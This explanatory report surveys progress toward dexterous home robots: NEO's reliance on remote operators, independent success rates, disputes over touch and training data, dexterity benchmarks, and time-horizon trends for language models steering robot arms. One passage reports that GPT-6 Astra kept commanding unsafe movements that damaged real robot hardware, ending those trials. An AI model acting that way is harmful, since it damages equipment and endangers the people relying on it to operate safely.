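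Longer chores also require a robot to remember what it has already done. By March, Physical Intelligence had added short-term and long-term memory to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes. In February, it quoted a commercial partner that reported higher success rates with each generation of models but still employed a "remote intervention team".

The best-known robot for private homes is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, it completed no tasks on its own, and an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in one of the first press trials, NEO needed over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell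 while closing a dishwasher.

A person was making all the decisions, so those slow results show roughly what the robot's body and remote controls allowed at the time. Better AI alone would not have made it as quick as a person. 1X has since given NEO new hands with touch sensors and grip-force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

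1X (2026) says it sold its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days in October 2025. Buyers could reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit, so the number is better evidence of interest than of completed sales. In April 2026 the company opened a factory in California that can build 10,000 robots a year, and it plans to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. The first robots went to its own laboratory and to internal tests in homes, and the company planned to deliver to customers later in 2026. Customers outside the United States have to wait until at least 2027.

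Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, said that its NEO robot would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. SMARTmania describes a more limited product, saying that the first owners' robots can do only basic chores alone. For anything else, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States sees through the robot's cameras and guides it, and 1X uses these sessions to train its model. 1X is open about this arrangement, but it makes sales a poor measure of progress, because many homes could have a robot while people elsewhere do most of the difficult work. The weekly hours of remote help per robot would be a more useful measure, and a steady fall would show that the robots were learning.

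### Independent tests

Nearly all of these success rates come from companies that sell robots or the models that control them. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a much lower success rate from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, fail roughly one attempt in three, according to the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

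A 12% success rate is consistent with Physical Intelligence's 52% and DYNA's 99.4%. Each company trained its robots for the tasks it reported, and DYNA repeated one task in one place, whereas a broad test includes chores that nobody has prepared the robot for. An owner who wants a single chore done can look at the rate for that chore, but the broad rate is more relevant to someone who expects a robot to replace a housekeeper.

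Independent tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. A language model can answer thousands of questions overnight, but someone has to buy the robot and put the shirts back in a heap after every attempt. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, in which volunteers compare two models on the same task. The results feed an Elo rating like those of chess players, which goes up when a model beats a strong opponent. This takes fewer trials than measuring every model on every task. But an Elo rating only ranks the models against each other, so the best of them could still be far worse than a person. Some teams also volunteered to assess other people's models and then often left the evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

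Holson's contest is cheaper to run because competitors film themselves. When he announced the second round, four tasks or variants from the first were still open, including peeling an orange. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled one by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had with a tool. It also claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence's times on the key and sock tasks (GMT8 Press, *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics*, 2026).

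In the harder second round, the robot has to separate an egg yolk using the shell, hammer in a nail, open a granola bar, and help a person carry a coffee table through a door. One gold medal requires it to put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes, because robots are allowed ten times as long as Holson took. Another set of humanoid challenges, linked to the American standards institute NIST, was due for 6 to 9 December 2026.

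Contests like these measure whether a robot can do a chore at all. To test Fan's forecast, the organisers would also need to have people do the same chores, then show both results to judges who don't know which is which. They could start with towels, where robots have come closest to human reliability.

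## The dispute over hands, touch and training data

Physical Intelligence completed most of Holson's tasks with cameras and simple pincers, but roboticists disagree about how much more this approach can achieve. Some expect robots to match humans at tasks that demand precise finger placement, timing and force, once developers train larger models on many more recordings of people and robots at work. Others think human-level hands are more than a decade away because the recordings leave out something essential.

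### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, is a prominent sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about robots, cars and spaceflight and promised to review them every January until 2050. For each, he gave the earliest year he thought it could happen, the latest year, or both. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) commented on the predictions that depend on hands or on moving around a home.

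| Prediction from 2018 | Date | His comment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | Suction grippers are much better, but jointed hands have improved very slowly |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration in 2025 at the earliest, in use in 2028 at the earliest | No demonstration yet, and he now expects none in use this decade |
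| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 at the earliest | Laboratories have shown only single tasks |
| A robot can get around almost any American home | Demonstration in 2026 at the earliest, affordable product in 2035 at the earliest | No demonstration that copes with clutter and even one step |

In 2025 he added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" for the ten years to 2036. That September he also wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, or after September 2035.

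Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. Only an early success can refute an "at the earliest" date, so slow progress always counts in Brooks's favour. "Pathetic" has no threshold, and he allows that robots' dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. The prediction about profit is easier to check, because one company with a profitable humanoid could refute it. The 2018 and 2025 dates also fit together awkwardly, though Brooks wrote "I hope!" beside the 2040 date. If hands are still pathetic in 2036 but dexterous ones are generally available by 2040, most of the progress has to happen in four years, unless "dexterous" means something well short of human.

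He judges that his 2018 predictions as a whole have been slightly too optimistic. He scores these predictions himself, but few other forecasters in this dispute have published a list that anyone could check.

### What cameras leave out

Brooks begins *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, three successes that encourage the other side. In each case a network learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to learn which parts of the signal a listener needs. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Nobody has an equivalent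 for touch. Engineers can't record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else, so they don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs.

A human hand produces a lot of sensory information to record. Its hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady indentation, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force.

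Brooks illustrates the importance of these signals with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

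According to Brooks, companies trying to teach humanoids dexterity mostly collect data without these signals. Figure announced in September 2025 that it would train its robots on first-person video of people. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. Teleoperation records a robot's movements directly, but the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, estimated from videos that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to thread a needle.

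Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. The robots' policies usually react directly to the latest sensor readings, whereas he suspects that people follow a plan, such as "grip, lift, turn", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

### How strong the touch argument is

The match videos are weaker evidence than they look. They show one person who had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingertips and then lost that feeling. A reader of Brooks's post objected that a machine that never had touch might learn to do the job another way, perhaps with different sensors. Brooks told another reader that his argument is not about speed, and that current methods won't be able to learn the tasks at all. The videos don't support a claim that strong, because the woman still lit the match in half a minute with numb fingertips.

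Brooks gives a better example in the same discussion. People can reach into a bag pocket they can't see into, recognise the objects by feel, and pull out the one they want. Video from an ordinary camera outside the pocket can't help with that, however much of it is collected. He was replying to a reader who mentioned Kim Stenger, a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. He said she has built a remarkably independent life, but that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

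Another reader pointed out that sceptics used to say the same about language, which they thought a machine could not master without experience of the things words refer to. Kapor's side of the 2029 bet rests on a similar argument, and language models' performance in short conversations has counted against it. Brooks admits that language models surprised him too. But a language model's training data are text, so they contain examples of what it has to produce. Video doesn't record the force a robot hand has to produce, so a film of someone holding an egg looks almost the same whether the grip is safe or slightly too tight.

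The Physical Intelligence results count against Brooks more directly. In September 2025 he cited Holson's challenge to illustrate the dexterity that humanoids lacked, singling out two tasks: hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later a robot had cleaned its fingers. It could not hang the shirt because of the gripper's size, not a lack of touch. Brooks could reply that two pincers are easier to clean than five fingers, and that the robots failed almost half the time across the challenge. Still, camera-trained robots did much more, and sooner, than his argument would suggest.

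Companies that make robot hands have begun to add touch sensors. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of research and products, reports that touch became a selling point in 2026. Xiaomi advertises a hand with 1,500 touch-sensing points, and Figure says its fingertips can detect a force equivalent to three grams. A human hand has 17,000 receptors, far more than Xiaomi's, but a robot may not need so many. In one experiment, researchers cut the sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21, and the hand kept 93% of its performance.

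However, manufacturers use different kinds of sensor in different places, so touch recordings from one hand are hard to reuse on another. This supports Brooks's point that there is no standard way to store touch. His argument is strong against the training methods of 2025, but weaker as a reason for a ten-year wait, because it doesn't show how long developers will need to collect the right data. He bases the ten years on a rule of thumb from his career, that robot technologies need at least ten more years after the first laboratory demonstrations to become dependable products.

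### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is concerned with the amount of data more than its kind. He explains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that he calculated how long one person would need to read all the text used to train language models. The answer was about 100,000 years. If we assume a reader who covers 250 words a minute and never sleeps, that comes to

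100,000 years × 525,960 minutes × 250 words ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ words

or 13 trillion words. The same period contains about 877 million hours. The table compares this with three collections of data on human or robot movement that Pei lists.

| Collection | Hours | Non-stop years | Share of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World, recorded on 100 teleoperated robots | 2,976 | 0.3 | 0.0003% |
| Largest collection from wearable devices, according to the press | More than 500,000 | 57 | 0.06% |
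| Web video in a test of the Liber-0 model | 2,000,000 | 228 | 0.2% |

Teleoperation can't close the gap at any plausible cost, because an operator produces only eight hours of data in eight hours of work. Ten thousand operators each working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to close it. Goldberg also doubts the alternatives. Videos don't give the exact movements in three dimensions, and simulation works for running and acrobatics but has not worked for useful tasks with the hands. He doesn't expect humanoids to perform surgery or serve as butlers within two, five or "even 10 years".

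The comparison assumes that an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are about equally useful to a learning system, and nobody knows whether they are. Goldberg thinks that robots will need more data than language models did. But an eight-year-old can do all of Holson's tasks after only about 70,000 hours of life. Children also learn to talk from far fewer than 13 trillion words, so the 100,000 years measure how much data one training method used for language, not how much a better method would need. Robot developers also rarely start from nothing, since many of their models have already been trained on text and images.

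Goldberg's solution could close the gap suddenly. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to build robots that work well enough to sell, then train better models on the data the robots collect on the job. He gives the examples of Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 730 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's figure in about 14 months. 1X's planned production alone would supply such a fleet by the end of 2027. But customers will not keep 100,000 robots busy for 20 hours a day until the robots are fairly dexterous, and data from repeated towel folding would do little to train a model to handle light bulbs.

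### Unused computing power

Those who expect fast progress can point out that robotics has used very little of the computing power available to it. Epoch AI estimated the training computation of 26 models that had controlled real robots in manipulation tasks, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the largest of their time. Comparing it with the trend for leading AI models in general suggests that, in August 2025, the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much computation.

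Even the 1% includes all the earlier training on text and images. The largest amount Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about 10²³ operations, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. xAI's language model Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 5,000 times as many.

The fitted trend in training computation for manipulation models rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, doubling every five to six months. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take about three years. But some of the companies that build these models also build the largest language models, so they already have enough computing power to make that increase in a single training run. Epoch AI concludes that something other than computing power is limiting the models, probably a shortage of data and perhaps the robots' hardware. If the data shortage ended, the unused computing power could lead to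 rapid gains.

This conclusion rests partly on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary. The comparison is more than a year old and omits many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because their developers published too little to allow an estimate. It is consistent with Goldberg's view that data are scarce, but it leads to a different forecast. If data are the obstacle, a cheap new source could change the pace of progress within months, whereas overcoming a shortage of computing power would require building more data centres, which takes years.

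### What a scaling law predicts

Video of people at work is the most plausible cheap source of training data. With a scaling law, developers could estimate what they would gain from it. The law relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters, or to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Developers train several models of increasing size or on increasing amounts of data, fit a curve to the errors, and extend the curve to predict the error of a larger training run.

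Pei describes such a result for EgoScale, a model that learned from first-person video of people before it learned to control a robot. Its error on recordings outside its training data fell by roughly the same amount each time the hours of human video grew by a fixed factor, and its robots completed more of their tasks. Generalist AI, an American start-up, claimed in November 2025 that its robot models' errors followed a power law, like the losses of the language models that Ziems and colleagues studied. The claim rests on the company's own private data, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

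A smooth fall in error does not translate directly into a skill. Suppose that a robot's typical error in placing its fingers is 20 millimetres after 1,000 hours of data and halves with every tenfold increase:

error = 20 mm × (hours / 1,000)^(−0.30)

Suppose also that the errors along one direction follow a normal distribution, with this value as the standard deviation. The robot can miss by 20 millimetres with a towel corner and still succeed, but by only 2 millimetres with a plug. These numbers are invented.

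| Hours of data | Typical error | Success with the towel | Success with the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 mm | 68% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 mm | 95% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 5 mm | Over 99.9% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 mm | Over 99.9% | 58% |

The same regular law produces very different progress on the two tasks. After 10,000 hours of data, someone judging by the towels would think the problem was nearly solved, while someone judging by the plug would think learning had barely begun. To insert the plug successfully 99% of the time, the robot would need about 50 million hours of data, roughly 100 times as much as the largest wearable collection in the press reports.

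The law also gives no dates. A hundredfold increase in data would take between six and seven years if the amount doubled every year, or two years if it grew tenfold every year. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how fast companies will collect data, which depends on their budgets and on how well the robots sell.

A more serious problem is that hours of different kinds of data can't simply be added together. In the Liber-0 test, 10,000 hours recorded with gloves produced better results than 2 million hours of web video, although the later training was identical. An hour with gloves was thus worth more than 200 hours of video. In another project, DexWild, mixing human and robot data five to one gave worse results than mixing them two to one. Pei concludes that human data are useful to the extent that the movements, camera views and contacts match the robot's.

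The Liber-0 result supports Brooks's view that companies relying on video are collecting the wrong data. But gloves are fairly cheap and people can wear them while they do their normal work, so the right data may be easier to collect than he expects. The result also doesn't show how much touch data itself helps, because gloves record finger movements much more accurately than web video does, even when they don't record force.

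Finally, a scaling law describes error on the kind of data used to fit it. A model trained on video could become excellent at predicting where a person's fingers will go next without learning how hard they press. Its error would keep falling, and the curve would not show that information about force was missing.

### How researchers measure hands

Developers can't forecast human-level dexterity without a way to measure it. Manufacturers usually advertise a hand's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways its joints can move. Some count only the joints that a motor can move separately, while others include joints that follow their neighbours, so one widely used hand could be listed as having 6 or 12. Pei finds that the most advanced hands are converging on 20 to 22 separately controlled joints. Xiaomi, which sells a hand with 21 such joints, compared hands on 1,827 factory procedures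 and reported that those with 17 to 21 held objects stably 15% to 38% more often than simpler ones, with little further gain beyond 23.

A second measure is how many of 33 standard human grasps a hand can form. It is no longer informative, because cheap hands can now form all 33. One such hand has an average peak fingertip force of only 2.14 newtons, about enough to support a 200-gram weight.

Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, measure performance instead. Their benchmark, POMDAR, has 18 tasks that any laboratory can make with a 3D printer. In 12 of them the hand has to move an object with its fingers, for example by working a pair of chopsticks along a curved rail or turning a wheel step by step. In the other six it picks up an object and moves it. Guide rails stop the robot from using its arm to make up for a clumsy hand.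 The score for each task is

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is the fraction of the task completed. Speed is the average time of six human volunteers divided by the robot's time, so a typical person scores about 1.

The weights give slow robots high scores. A hand that completes a task but takes four times as long as a person scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The woman with numb fingertips would get about this score for lighting her match, relative to her own normal time. A robot that took ten times as long as a person would still score 0.82. Liconti and colleagues chose the weights because robots still find it hard to finish such tasks at all, but anyone who uses the benchmark to estimate when robots will reach human-level dexterity should look at speed separately.

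One study tested four versions of a robot hand, with between 5 and 16 working joints, all controlled by the same person wearing motion-capture gloves. Going from two fingers to three helped a great deal, but going from three to five helped little until the fingers could also spread sideways. Even the full hand could not reliably keep turning an object without dropping it.

That failure matters to the dispute because a person was in control. The operator had practised and knew what to do, so better planning would not have been enough. The fault must lie in the hand, the controls, or the operator's inability to feel the object. Recordings of such sessions could hardly teach a robot to do these tasks well, but a robot might still learn them by trial and error, as some robot hands have learned to turn a cube in their fingers. The study includes no scores for autonomous robots, so it can't show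 how close AI has come to matching a person.

A rival proposal, DexBench, starts from what customers need. Ryu, Ahn and Cho, executives at the robotics company RLWRLD, describe it in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*. They divide factory, logistics and service work into 18 basic tasks and about 80 typical cases, and distinguish five kinds of difficulty: finding a stable grip, placing contact accurately, acting at the right moment, sensing force, and recovering from a failed attempt. Lifting a box off a shelf involves one of these, while pushing in an electrical connector involves all five. A factory could use DexBench to determine whether a particular robot suits its production line, but the article gives no scores, and RLWRLD sells robot technology to the kind of customers who would use the test.

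None of these scores measures durability, which Pei regards as the main limit on using hands at work. Leading products are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day, so a hand would reach its rated life in 30 to 62 days. Actual life depends on the weight of the objects, and companies that integrate the hands into robots say some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. A household robot would grasp far less often, so its hands could last for years.

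### Executives' dates

The earliest dates come from people who sell robots or the chips inside them. When Brooks wrote in September 2025, many people in the industry predicted that humanoids would be able to do human manual work within two years (by September 2027), and more cautious ones expected a significant economic effect within five (by September 2030). Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the humanoid Optimus, has claimed that robots will outdo human surgeons within five years, according to The Robot Report, and that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue.

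Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million of the country's roughly 130 million households. If 100,000 households had a robot at the end of 2027, the number would have to grow about fivefold in each of the next three years. By comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. Home robots are easier to mass-produce than rockets, but people would also have to find them worth buying.

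Some executives became more cautious within months. Brooks, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes an industry meeting in late 2025 where several founders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, the company behind the laundry trial with Physical Intelligence, said the technology was not yet good enough to make the idea work. He compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Such statements deserve more weight than the optimistic ones because they could cost the speakers investment.

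The sceptics have commercial interests too. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why anyone would build those when humanoids were about to take over most jobs. Goldberg advises companies to sell working robots first and collect data later, which is what his company, Ambi Robotics, does. This doesn't make either man wrong, but nobody in the dispute is neutral, so the arguments and measurements should count for more than the forecast dates.

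### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the touch argument by training two copies of the same robot, one with touch sensors and one without, on the same tasks for the same number of hours, then repeating the comparison with ten and a hundred times as much data. The tasks should include some where a camera can't see the object, such as finding a key in a bag. If the copy without touch caught up, Brooks would be wrong about what dexterity requires. If it stayed behind or stopped improving, more video would not solve the problem. Pei describes an early result that favours touch. In MILE, a system that pairs a robot hand with a matching device worn by the operator, fingertip touch sensors raised the success rate by 25% on average. The result covers only one amount of data, so it can't show whether the advantage would shrink with more.

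Companies that believe in scaling could make their claims testable by publishing a prediction before each large training run. A developer might forecast that ten times more data will raise success at plugging in a cable from 31% to 58%, and let outsiders run the trials. A few correct forecasts would be much better evidence than a smooth curve of the model's prediction errors, because they would link the amount of data to a physical skill. Annual POMDAR results for robots working without an operator would show how quickly robots were making such gains, if the organisers reported speed as well as the combined score.

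A slower test is to wait for the forecast dates. Brooks's forecast would be wrong if a company made a profit from dexterous humanoids before September 2035, and the two-year predictions of September 2025 can be checked in September 2027. But Brooks also expects that within fifteen years many robots with wheels, pincers or suction cups will be sold as humanoids, and that special-purpose hands may do well at particular jobs. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance whether such machines count as dexterous humanoids.

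## Robot arms steered by language models and the shape of the growth curve

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, published in October 2026, Leet, Menon and colleagues, mostly from the start-up Robocurve, had language models move a pair of robot arms directly and found that the best score doubled every 53.9 days. Unlike a scaling law for robot training, this growth rate is tied to dates. The models were general-purpose, not robot foundation models trained for such work. Leet and colleagues estimated the trend the way METR does for software, so their result shares some strengths and weaknesses with METR's.

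### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds. Systems usually do better on tasks that take people less time, and METR describes this pattern with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average for software tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. With that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

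| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This logistic curve relates success to task length for one system and says nothing about growth over time. To measure growth, METR takes the record holders, the systems with a longer horizon than any released before them. It plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In January 2026, for example, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes:

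log₂(320/60) ≈ 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months

Across all record holders, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The longest horizons are also the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best systems. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it analysed the runs.

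### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage for each system. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage, given the task lengths.

| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
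|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it warned that people may create benchmarks mainly for tasks on which they expect rapid progress, and that benchmark tasks are usually easier than real ones because they have to be cheap to run and score.

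The method also fails where length is a poor guide to difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths were one minute and 45 minutes, the odds of a correct answer fell by only about half over five and a half doublings in length, a slope of roughly 0.14. METR considers slopes below 0.25 too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

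METR reports no doubling time for robot manipulation. It mentions RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, only as a source of data for possible future work. Task length could be a poor guide to difficulty here too. Lighting a match takes a person seven seconds and folding a basket of towels takes several minutes, but folding the towels is easier for a robot. Tesla's software was the only system in the comparison that controlled a machine in the physical world, and its progress was the slowest.

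### Language models in control of an arm

A language model steering a robot arm receives camera images and the arm's position, then outputs a target, such as a point in space, the gripper's angle and how far to open it. Conventional software calculates the joint angles and moves the arm, and the model receives new images. Engineers call the software that connects the model to the robot a harness.

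Three studies from 2026 reported very different results for language models steering robot arms. In July, researchers from Anthropic and their co-authors tested models in a simulated kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026, *Claude plays robotics*). Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but any error could ruin the attempt. The simulator paused while the model responded, so slow replies don't explain the failures.

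*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested three language models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts, averaged over five categories of task, and ranked above all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same harness.

Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It arranged digits to make the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised model. In a task based on mahjong, the best specialised model succeeded 90% of the time and Astra never did. Astra completed 31% of open-ended tasks but only 4% of those that required precision. Leet and colleagues report that Zhang's team stopped its tests on real arms after 33 trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the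 hardware.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) had far better results with Astra on real arms in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. They let it write and run its own programs, gave it a camera that measures depth, and allowed up to two hours per attempt. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups.

| Task | Successes | Average time | Average cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
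| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 minutes | $17 |
| Build a block pyramid from a picture | 10 of 10 | 22 minutes | $12 |
| Turn six dice to show the same number | 10 of 10 | 38 minutes | $21 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 minutes | $8 |
| Fold a towel, one arm moving at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 minutes | $24 |

With so few trials, even a perfect score leaves the reliability uncertain. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time would get a perfect score in about one of every 18 sets of ten trials. The gap in speed is clearer, since a person could turn the six dice in well under a minute. A version of the harness that grouped several movements into one reply cut the average for the eight parts to 7.6 minutes and succeeded in five of five trials. Much of the delay therefore came from how the model and the robot exchanged information.

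### The 53.9-day doubling time

These studies tested different models on different tasks, so they can't show a growth rate. Leet and colleagues gave nine models the same six tasks on the same pair of real robot arms. The models had to stack bowls, put objects in a safe, sort objects, cap a pen, pack and pour toy fruit, and stand bottles upright. Some models ran with several settings, including different reasoning efforts, which control how much computation a model uses before it answers. The researchers tested 15 configurations in all, with 20 trials per task for each.

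A trial ended when the model declared the task finished, gave up, caused a hardware fault or used its 40th action. Leet and colleagues divided each task into stages and scored each trial by the furthest stage it reached, even if the robot later undid the work. In the safe task, each of the three objects placed inside earned 25%, and closing the lid brought the score to 100%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 48.4%, 0.13 percentage points above Claude Opus 5.5. Leet and colleagues followed METR in fitting a line to the logarithm of the record scores. For models released between July and the end of September, the slope gave a doubling time of 53.9 days (95% interval: 36.1 to 59.5 days).

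The near tie at the top noticeably affects the estimated doubling time. When the researchers resampled the trials, Argon set a new record in 45% of the samples, and the estimate was typically around 53 days. In the other 55%, the last record came on 22 September, and the estimate was typically around 42 days. Leaving out one record holder at a time gave estimates from 44.3 to 61.1 days.

That interval covers chance variation between trials but not differences in how thoroughly the researchers tested each model. They ran Opus 5 only at medium reasoning effort, but ran Opus 5.5 at medium, high and extra-high. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% at high effort and about 48.3% at extra-high, a ten-point difference that would take 18 days to gain on the fitted trend. Testing a model in more configurations also raises the chance that it sets a record by luck. If the researchers had tested the older models at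 the same range of settings, those models might have scored higher and the estimated growth might have been slower.

GPT-6 Astra graded every trial from the camera footage, although it was one of the nine models under test. It didn't obviously favour itself, since its best score was below the best scores of Argon and Opus 5.5. Adding 10% to every model's score would also leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong if Astra misjudged clumsy attempts differently from smooth ones, because the older models made more clumsy attempts. The paper reports no comparison with human graders. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes the start-up as a public benefit corporation that offers to evaluate other companies' models and robots, so the company has some commercial interest in the subject but not in any one model.

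The researchers' account of the failures shows that stronger models were better at grasping objects and at checking whether they held them. Weaker models often closed the gripper on nothing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for several of the stronger models. The bowls had walls so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not it held one. Stronger models checked by lifting, while weaker ones wasted actions regrasping bowls they already held. Models rarely got stuck, and most low scores came from running out of actions or making an irreversible mistake, such as squeezing the pen cap so that it shot out of reach. The score therefore mainly measures how much a model can do in 40 actions, and a higher limit would almost certainly raise it.

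### Fitting the same scores with two curves

If 48.4% on 30 September, when Google announced Argon, doubles every 53.9 days, it reaches 96.8% on 23 November and passes 100% two days later:

53.9 × log₂(100/48.4) ≈ 56 days

At the ends of the 95% interval, the exponential reaches 100% on 7 November and 1 December 2026. A score can't exceed 100%, so the exponential must stop fitting the scores by about the start of December, even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

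A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% avoids this impossibility. On such a curve the odds of success, y/(100 − y), grow exponentially, and the percentage follows from the odds. Two points are enough to fix the curve. The first record dates from 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and running the 53.9-day trend back 83 days from 48.4% puts it at about 16.6%:

- 9 July: 16.6/83.4 ≈ 0.20
- 30 September: 48.4/51.6 ≈ 0.94

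The odds rose 4.7-fold in 83 days, doubling every 37 days. A score of 95% corresponds to odds of 19, which is another 4.3 doublings. At the same rate, that would take 161 days, until about 10 March 2027.

The true ceiling may be lower than 100%. The bottles stood so far away that the arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them, and a limit on how far the grippers could tilt made the bottles even harder to turn. In 180 trials with the models' best configurations, only six ended with one bottle standing, and none with two. If the models keep failing that task, the average can't rise much above five-sixths, or 83%. The table shows the exponential and both logistic curves, all drawn through the same two points.

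| Date | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 20 August 2026 | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| 30 September 2026 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
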